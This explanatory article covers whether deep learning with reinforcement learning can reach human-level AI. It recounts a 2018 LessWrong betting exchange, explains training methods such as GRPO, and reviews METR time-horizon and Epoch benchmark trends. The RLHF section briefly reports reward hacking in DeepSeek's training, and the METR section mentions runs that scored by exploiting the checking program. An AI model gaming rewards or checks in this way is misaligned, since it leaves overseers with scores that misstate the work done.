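# Can deep learning with reinforcement learning reach human-level AI soon, and how to bet on it

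## The claim, and an attempt to bet on it in 2018

Deep learning and reinforcement learning are two ways for a computer program to learn a task without a programmer writing out the steps. Researchers often combine them, and the combination has produced programs that play Go and complex video games at champion level, controllers for walking robots and, more recently, systems that write software and prove theorems. Some researchers expect larger networks and more training to produce AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work within years. Others expect progress to flatten before that point. People on both sides have tried to bet on the question. Two parties made an early attempt in September 2018, in the comments under a blog post, but never agreed on a bet.

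### Terms

A neural network consists of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Constantin, in an essay on whether such networks can reach general intelligence, explains that in all of them each unit takes in values from the units before it, combines them according to the weights, transforms the result and passes it on. Deep learning means training a network that has many layers of these units. The training program gives the network an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network usually does well on new examples too, provided they resemble the old ones. *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) describes deep learning as a statistical technique for approximating the patterns in large collections of data, although the word "neurons" suggests a brain.

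In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from rewards that score the outcomes of its actions, without being given the correct answers. The training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable. The system's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and in deep RL the policy is a neural network.

OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, shows how this works and comes up repeatedly in the 2018 exchange. In *Reinforcement Learning Progress*, Altman explained that OpenAI's staff designed the rewards but gave the program no human games to copy. It learned by playing against itself, and each version beat the version of two weeks earlier 90 to 95% of the time. According to *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, it played 180 years' worth of games every day, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. Altman concluded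 that deep RL can solve extremely hard problems given enough computing power and a really good simulation of the problem. The second condition is hard to meet because most human work comes with no such simulation.

Human-level AI here means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as people do. Many sources call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A program that beats everyone at Dota but can do nothing else falls far short.

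### Three claims that travel together

The statement that deep learning with RL will lead to human-level AI usually combines three claims: that the method can get there, that it will get there soon, and that it will need no new idea. Someone can accept one of these and reject another. Constantin explicitly does not claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle, but expects that if it arrives within a hundred years or so, it will be because of a conceptual breakthrough and not because people kept enlarging existing systems. Marcus, in *Deep Learning*, a critical survey from 2018, likewise argued that other techniques must supplement deep learning to reach AGI. That view is compatible with an early date if somebody finds the missing techniques quickly.

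The parties to a bet can define "soon" by writing down a date. "Without a new idea" is much harder to define, because researchers change their methods all the time and someone has to decide which changes count. Constantin roughly classes neural networks themselves and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, as major advances, and particular network designs, such as the convolutional networks that suit images, as minor ones. Some people had told Constantin that not even minor advances would be necessary, which Constantin thought very unlikely. But someone who expects two or three more minor advances could be on either side of the argument, depending on how the terms of the bet describe them.

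### The exchange under Ngo's post

Richard Ngo posted *Deep learning—deeper flaws?* on the discussion site LessWrong on 24 September 2018. He summarised four critiques of deep learning, including the objections that networks cannot reason about causes or recombine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. The critique of reinforcement learning was more practical. One well-known program needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level at an Atari game that a person picks up in a minute or two. Even successful methods failed in 20 or 30% of training runs, depending on the random starting point. Ngo took the critiques seriously but still expected the next breakthroughs in AI to come from some kind of neural network.

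A comment under *Deep learning—deeper flaws?* argued that people had often declared a problem beyond neural networks, and that small changes to the algorithms, with far more data and computing power, had then solved it. The commenter thought human-level AI might need a few more real insights, or that further scaling might be enough.

Ilya Shpitser, who wrote elsewhere on LessWrong as one of a group at Johns Hopkins University, replied sceptically (*All of Ilya Shpitser's Comments + Replies*). He argued that deep learning is a form of regression, or fitting a function to data, and that more scale would not help because working out what causes what is generally a different kind of problem. The commenter interstice answered that deep RL already handled tasks that seemed to require complicated causal thinking, such as Dota, and asked for an example of a task it could not do.

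Shpitser conceded that RL can learn about causes, because it can run a practically unlimited number of experiments inside a toy world. But he argued that deep learning was then only a component of a larger algorithm, which needed insights of its own, and he asked why deep learning should get all the credit. He added that Dota was far from solved.

This narrowed the disagreement considerably. Interstice accepted that the network needs some further structure around it and asked how complicated that structure has to be. Interstice thought there was at least a 10% chance that it could be quite simple, just RL algorithms modestly better than those of 2018 together with very large networks. Shpitser saw no reason to expect it to be simple, and pointed out that even engineers building self-driving cars at companies such as Uber were assembling their systems from hand-designed parts. Interstice conceded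 that the approach might "run out of steam", but said it was hard to tell while the programs had less computing power and data than a person gets in a lifetime.

Shpitser thought it was easy to tell that deep learning with RL would stop making progress, and he would gladly bet against any claim that it would produce human-level AI in a stated number of years.

Interstice hesitated to bet because human-level AI could destroy the world, or change it so much that money lost its value. Even so, interstice offered 20:1 odds that no human-level AI based on deep learning and RL would exist within 25 years. Another reader suggested that Shpitser pay at once and collect later, an arrangement that other bettors have since used. Shpitser did not take the offer, and he objected to the worry behind it. He wrote that people often told him they could not bet on their beliefs about the end of the world.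 In his view, anyone who cannot turn an insight into a bet with a checkable outcome has stopped being an empiricist. He asked whether interstice could name something beyond toy problems that the method would do within five years.

Interstice proposed an even-odds bet on a two-legged robot that could run on rough terrain. Shpitser turned it down because such a robot would not surprise him. He wrote, "That's bipedalism, not strides towards general intelligence," and the negotiation ended.

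### What the 20:1 offer was worth to each side

Under the long offer Shpitser would have staked 20 units to win 1, and interstice would have staked 1 to win 20. Let q be the probability that no such AI exists by September 2043. Shpitser's expected gain is then

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 20 = 21q − 20.

This equals zero at q = 20/21, or about 95.2%, the bet's break-even probability. (Interstice gave it as 96%.) In general, a person who stakes *a* to win *b* breaks even at a/(a + b), so the bet is worth taking only for someone more confident than that.

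Two people with different beliefs can both want it:

| | Probability of such AI by 2043 | Calculation | Expected gain, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 | +0.79 |
| Believer | 10% | 0.10 × 20 − 0.90 × 1 | +1.10 |

Each side expects a profit because each uses a different probability, but the bet creates no money, so they cannot both be right. With these two beliefs, any odds between 9:1 and 99:1 would have looked good to both sides. The believer does not have to think human-level AI is likely. Interstice said it was merely plausible, and at 20:1 a probability of 5% is enough to expect a profit.

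The table's figures are more precise than the beliefs stated in the thread. Shpitser called himself "fairly sure" and never gave a number. If he meant 90%, he would have lost 1.1 units on average by taking the bet, so he was right to decline. Interstice gave a 10% chance that a simple method would be enough, but no date. If only half of that chance fell within the 25 years, Interstice's expected gain would drop from 1.10 units to 0.05.

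The worry about worthless money can also be quantified. Suppose that in a world with human-level AI, money is worth a fraction v of its present value. The believer's expected gain becomes 0.10 × 20v − 0.90, which is negative if v is below 0.45, so interstice could tolerate money losing at most 55% of its value. Shpitser also had a financial reason to hesitate. If the terms had required him to set the stake aside, he would have locked up 20 units for 25 years to earn 1, a total return of 5%.

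Even if they had agreed on the numbers, they had not settled what the offer meant by human-level AI "based" on deep learning and RL. If somebody built it in 2040 using very large networks, RL and one important new idea, Interstice could claim the 20 units because the system was plainly based on both methods. Shpitser could reply, as he already had about Dota, that the new idea was responsible for the success.

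### The running robot and the Dota program

The offer on the robot would have expired in late September 2023. The robot had to have two legs and be able to run on rough terrain like that in a video that interstice had linked, using a policy learned "from scratch" by deep learning and RL. The policy could be trained in simulation.

Some of this was already within reach when interstice made the offer. *Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Berseth and colleagues, March 2018) reported walking controllers trained for a realistic simulation of Cassie, a robot from Oregon State University that is little more than a pair of legs. The simulated robot crossed irregular ground without being able to see it. Three years later, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (2021) reported a policy that walked the physical Cassie at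 varying speeds and heights. But both projects rewarded the robot for imitating motions that the researchers supplied, so a strict judge could have refused to call it learning from scratch.

Interstice's best evidence dates from late July 2021, when Cassie covered 5 kilometres outdoors in just over 53 minutes (Lundeberg, 2021, *Bipedal robot developed at Oregon State learns to run*). ScienceBlog's *Bipedal robot makes history by learning to run, completing 5K* credits a deep RL algorithm with the running and says Cassie was the first biped to use machine learning to control a running gait on outdoor terrain. According to Snopes' *Cassie the Robot Made History By Completing a 5K Run* (2021), the claim to be first comes from the team itself. Cassie averaged about 5.7 kilometres an hour, a brisk walking pace for a person. The route crossed the university campus, and nothing in these accounts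 suggests rough ground. Jonathan Hurst, who directed the robot's development, said that his students had combined machine learning with biomechanics and existing approaches to robot control, which again counts against "from scratch". The team later set a Guinness record over 100 metres, according to ASME's *With the Help of AI, Bipedal Robot Learns to Run*, but a sprint record shows speed rather than an ability to cope with rough terrain.

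A much closer match appeared in January 2024, about four months after the deadline. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) describes a robot that ran 100 metres in as little as 27.06 seconds and also ran over slopes without external sensors or any explicit estimate of the terrain's height. The paper presents this as the first time a human-sized biped ran over large uneven terrain with both feet leaving the ground. If that is right, no human-sized robot had publicly met the terms by the deadline, although a smaller one might have. The paper's own experiments may also have taken place some time before it came out.

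The forecast about the technology was good, but the payout would have depended on how the bet's wording was read. On a loose reading, interstice would have won in the summer of 2021. On a strict reading, there was no clear winner in the published record by September 2023, and Shpitser could have refused to pay.

The Dota program progressed faster. Ngo had asked in the thread whether it would be surprising if the program became superhuman within a few months, without major changes, and the answer was "No." In April 2019, less than seven months later, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, under rules that still restricted the game. It is unclear how far this made it superhuman. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the match, quoted the OG player N0tail, who was certain that his team could win at least one of five more games and believed that over 50 games the team would start winning very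 reliably. Irpan also recalled that an earlier one-against-one version had beaten several professionals, but when OpenAI let the public play it, people found many odd strategies that worked against it.

Neither result gave Shpitser a reason to change his mind about human-level AI. He had said beforehand that a running robot would not surprise him, so he had no reason to bet against one at even odds. Interstice expected the robot too. A payout would have shown who read the contract better, but it would not have helped answer the question about general intelligence.

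## How deep learning and reinforcement learning are combined in current systems

OpenAI Five, the Dota program of the 2018 exchange, started from random weights and got all its skill from reinforcement learning. Developers now first train a very large network to predict text, then show it good answers, and then apply RL. The makers of the most capable systems, called frontier models, mostly keep the details private, but some companies that release their models' weights also describe the training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek placed this model about three to six months behind the best closed ones on reasoning tests, so its methods are a reasonable but uncertain guide to frontier practice.

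### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them. The network reads a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program compares this output with the token that really does. For a text of T tokens the loss, or measure of error, is

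L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A token that got a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and one that got 0.5 adds 0.69. Training shifts the weights to lower the average.

The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes the training corpus as unlabelled. Developers can therefore use enormous amounts of data. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and other documents. A year earlier, *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion for a rival Chinese model.

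Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions in the same style. But predicting the next line of a proof or a program well takes some grasp of mathematics or programming, and the later stages build on that.

### Demonstrations and preferences

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the network to predict the response tokens, using the same kind of loss as before. The network then answers questions instead of continuing them, and it can write requests to outside tools in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples and has no chance to find methods that people did not demonstrate.

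RL from human feedback uses people's judgements in place of example answers. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen response a higher score. When people prefer response a to response b, the reward model's loss is −log σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the score and σ turns the difference between scores into a probability. RL then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

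The reward model only approximates human judgement, so RL can find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek encountered this with R1, even though its 66,000 comparisons for helpfulness came from an earlier model rather than people. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

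For V4, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single score. Instead, the network that writes the answers also grades them against written criteria, and RL trains it to do both. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human annotations, but a grader that shares all its weights with the writer could also share the writer's mistakes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on another open model, describes a different problem with a separate judge used for research reports. The judge could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but the middle grade often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the developers converted the grades into a binary reward.

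### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RL with such verifiable rewards the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions).

DeepSeek's R1 project gave the clearest public demonstration of this combination. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers and the use of markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer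 during training and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded neither change. The responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added demonstrations and preference rewards when training the released version of R1.

These results come from tasks whose answers a program can check, which is not true of much human work. According to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the method has brought substantial gains in mathematics, logic puzzles, formal proof and code, while "fuzzy" tasks still need some other source of reward.

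### How a reward changes the weights

Let x be a problem, y an attempt at it, and π(y | x; θ) the probability that a policy with weights θ produces that attempt. The policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction

average of A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x; θ),

taken over many attempts. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, here the direction of change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of the attempt. A(y) is the advantage, which is the reward for the attempt minus the reward that one would expect on that problem. An attempt that did better than expected therefore becomes more probable, and one that did worse becomes less probable. The rule is old. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a paper on its present-day variants, cites an article on such algorithms that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

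The expected reward has to come from somewhere. A common earlier method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate it. DeepSeek's group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and compares each with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

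The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, with a weight of 0.58. All tokens in an attempt get the same weight, whether or not their step affected the answer. If a wrong attempt has nine sound steps and one mistake, all ten become less probable, while a pointless detour in a correct attempt becomes more probable. For steps that occur in both correct and wrong attempts, the increases and decreases tend to cancel. Over many problems, the habits that go with success become more common.

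The advantages depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. The large values in the rows for one and seven come from dividing by a small standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this extra weight on very hard and very easy problems as one of the method's biases. The bias may matter little in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

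The full GRPO objective also limits how far the policy can move. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy produced it. Training maximises the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D.

The clip function holds ρᵢ between the two limits. For example, with ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good attempt's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its earlier value. D measures how far the policy is from a reference copy of it, and β sets the penalty for that distance. At the first update ρᵢ equals 1, and apart from the penalty, the formula gives the same direction as the plain policy gradient. Developers vary these parts. R1's training used a small β of 0.001 and updated the reference copy every 400 steps, while Khatri and colleagues dropped the penalty.

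### Long tasks with tools

When a model works on a task with tools, it writes a command, software runs it, and the output goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends and a checker assigns the reward. *AgentMath* (2025) applies the group-relative formula unchanged to the whole sequence, so every action in it gets the same advantage. When a task takes hundreds of actions, a single reward at the end provides very little information about any one of them.

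Developers also have to build environments for the model to act in. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster, each an isolated computing environment where a model can execute commands without affecting anything outside. On a smaller scale, Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, trained a model on simulated retail service, where it had to follow shop policies and use tools while a simulated customer also took actions. In what they call a preliminary run, the average reward on test tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.44, which is still less than half the maximum.

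DeepSeek trains separate specialist models instead of combining all these kinds of RL in one final run. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that each specialist learns one field, such as mathematics, coding or tool use, from demonstrations and then through GRPO. More than ten specialists then act as teachers for a single student model. The student writes its own attempts, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the teachers. This last stage, called distillation, replaced a stage of mixed RL in the previous model. It gives the student information at every token, whereas a verifiable reward gives one number per attempt.

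### What starting from a base model changed

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned from self-play in a simulator, as OpenAI Five did. The game software supplied an exact result for each game and as many games as the computers could run. Because the opponent improved along with the learner, the games stayed challenging. A set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so once a model can solve them all, somebody has to find harder ones.

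Unlike those programs, a language model could hardly start RL from random weights. If it chose evenly among 128,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts, and RL would have no success to reinforce. Pretraining makes correct answers far more likely. R1's base model got 15.6% on AIME before any RL, so RL had successes to reinforce.

This has made RL possible without a simulated world. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical RL gets its data by interacting with an external simulator, whereas a language model answering single questions generates its own training data, so the main resource it needs is computing power to write attempts. For such tasks, developers can manage without the really good simulation of the problem that Altman set as a condition in 2018, if they have a reliable checker and a base model that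 sometimes succeeds.

The second requirement still rules out many problems. The same researchers built a hard set of problems that a base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, and the model rarely earned any reward on them. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Larger groups help but require more computation.

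RL also began as a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1's first version at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used in pretraining. (A GPU, or graphics processor, is the chip used for most AI training.) The share has probably grown since, as they cite a more than tenfold increase in RL computing between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and a similar jump between two versions of xAI's Grok. This outcome doesn't clearly support either side of the 2018 exchange. The update rule is about as simple as interstice had hoped, but R1 did most of its learning in pretraining, which didn't use RL.

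### Computation at the time of answering

A trained model can use more computation on a question by writing more before it answers. Researchers call this test-time computation, and it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.5, a public report on the model's abilities and safety, that RL trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, in which they try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

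DeepSeek tested the larger V4 model in three modes, with these scores in per cent:

| Test | No written reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
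| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Written reasoning greatly improves results in mathematics but adds only a few points on tests of academic knowledge. DeepSeek allowed longer texts at higher effort, but it also trained each mode with different RL settings and gave the maximum mode an extra instruction to check everything, so length alone does not explain the difference in results between modes.

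A developer can also run a model several times. The first version of R1 scored 77.9% on AIME, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among many attempts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that divides a task among several copies of an agent, which work at the same time. All these methods use more computation per question, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much was used.

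### The harness and the other parts

A language model only outputs tokens. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the task, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. For programming tests, DeepSeek used a harness with just two tools (a command line and a file editor) and a limit of 500 steps.

Changing the harness can change a model's score considerably. At maximum effort, the larger V4 model scored 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 48.2% in a harness that supplied web search and Python.

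A deployed system can therefore include many parts that are neither the main network nor a product of its RL:

- Search: the harness sends the model's queries to a search engine and returns the results. For formal proofs, DeepSeek provided a search engine for proof steps.
- Code execution: the model writes a program, and an ordinary computer runs it. In DeepSeek's work on formal mathematics, separate software checked each proof and counted it only if every step was valid.
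- External memory: the model can save notes in files and read them later. Software also decides what stays in the context, the text that the model has before it at any moment. When V4 uses tools, its earlier reasoning stays there throughout, but in ordinary conversation the software deletes it at each new message from the user.
- Hand-written rules and instructions, such as the step limit and V4's order to check everything.
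- Safeguards: Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and where these intervene, its scores fall to about the level of an older model.

RL can teach a model when to search or how to write a useful query, but engineers build the search engine separately. Whether a system with such additions counts as "deep learning with RL" depends on the terms of the bet.

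### What the laboratories keep private

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far less than DeepSeek. OpenAI (2026) ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest range on the form, in the summary of training content that European Union law requires for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ticked the same box in its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which also mentions that the data include prompts and preferences used in RL. That range covers both 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion. In the table of contents of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the sections on training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page.

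The companies are similarly general about computing power and methods. OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but calculating the total computation would also require the length of the run. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than its predecessor and credits improvements ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during RL. Neither company publishes the number of weights in its flagship models, the exact RL algorithm or the division of computing power between pretraining and RL. If one of them had found an important new method, outsiders might see the higher scores long before they learned the reason.

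## The case for human-level AI soon: measured trends and what they assume

Outsiders know little about how AI labs train their best models, but they can test what the models do. Most arguments that human-level AI is only a few years away start from such tests. Scores on several of them have climbed steadily for years, and people who expect human-level AI soon extrapolate from these trends.

### The argument in four premises

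Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Performance has risen predictably as developers put more computing power into pretraining and RL.
2. Those inputs will keep growing for several more years.
3. The tasks that researchers measure stand for cognitive work in general.
4. AI systems will speed up the research that improves them.

If performance improves with the inputs and the inputs keep growing, scores will keep rising. But higher scores are evidence of progress toward human-level AI only if the tested tasks are representative. The argument doesn't require research to speed up, which would mainly make human-level AI arrive sooner.

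In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that perception, language, social skill and generalisation would all develop in an agent that was good enough at maximising reward in a rich environment, because each helps it get reward. They gave no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, so the paper supports the method but not a date. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards taken from the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through RL. They also argue against relying on human text, which they think is running out as a source of progress.

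AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

Revenue growth is part of the evidence that inputs will keep growing, because more revenue pays for more computing power. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026.

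The oldest evidence for predictable performance is the scaling law for pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. But developers can't tell from the predicted loss alone whether the next model will be able to do a particular task, such as repairing a database.

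### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a task length, using the procedure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The test suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates of the length. It then runs the model in a harness six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs that scored by exploiting the checking program.

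Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write it as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model has an even chance, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Take Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for the 80% horizon. With h = 16, those two points make b equal to 1, and the curve then implies the following:

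| Length of task for a human expert | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 9% |

The ends of this table are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Still, the same model has a horizon of 16 hours or 10 minutes, depending on the failure rate an employer will accept.

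An even chance on two-hour tasks is also an average, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR warns against treating the time horizon as a length of ordinary work. The people it timed had no background in the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee or freelancer about two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

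### The series, and how far to extend it

These are some of METR's 50% horizons. The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026.

| Model | Date of release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
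| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress, so it matters little to the trend. A bigger problem is that the strongest models now complete most of the suite, and the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

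The doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR's first estimate, from data for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. The estimate in the January 2026 table was 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on that table, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months, though the institute's figure is for the 80% horizon.

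Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12), so reaching it would take log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 4 hours, it would take log₂(167/4) = 5.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 16 months (July 2027) |
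| 3.6 months | 12 months (March 2027) | 19 months (October 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 22 months (January 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 38 months (May 2029) |

The choice of doubling time moves the 50% date by 14 months. Requiring 80% success adds another 6 to 14 months. All these dates are still "soon" by the standard of the 25-year bet in 2018, so someone who accepts the trend can be quite wrong about its speed and still reach the same general conclusion.

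The trend could end. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and that small differences in the data then give very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The trend data therefore can't show whether a stall is coming. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is that laboratories could multiply RL computing tenfold while it was a small part of their budgets, but two tenfold increases from the level in R1's training would already make RL a far larger expense than pretraining.

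On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new measurements on a suite of tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. The growth therefore continued beyond the range that the old tasks could measure.

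### The Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. Epoch fits all of these together. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, and harder benchmarks can take over when models master the old ones.

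The best model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024 and found much slower growth before April 2024. Naam reports a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with each five-point rise. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the other recent estimates. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the rule was itself fitted to models in METR's sample.

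FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch, is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

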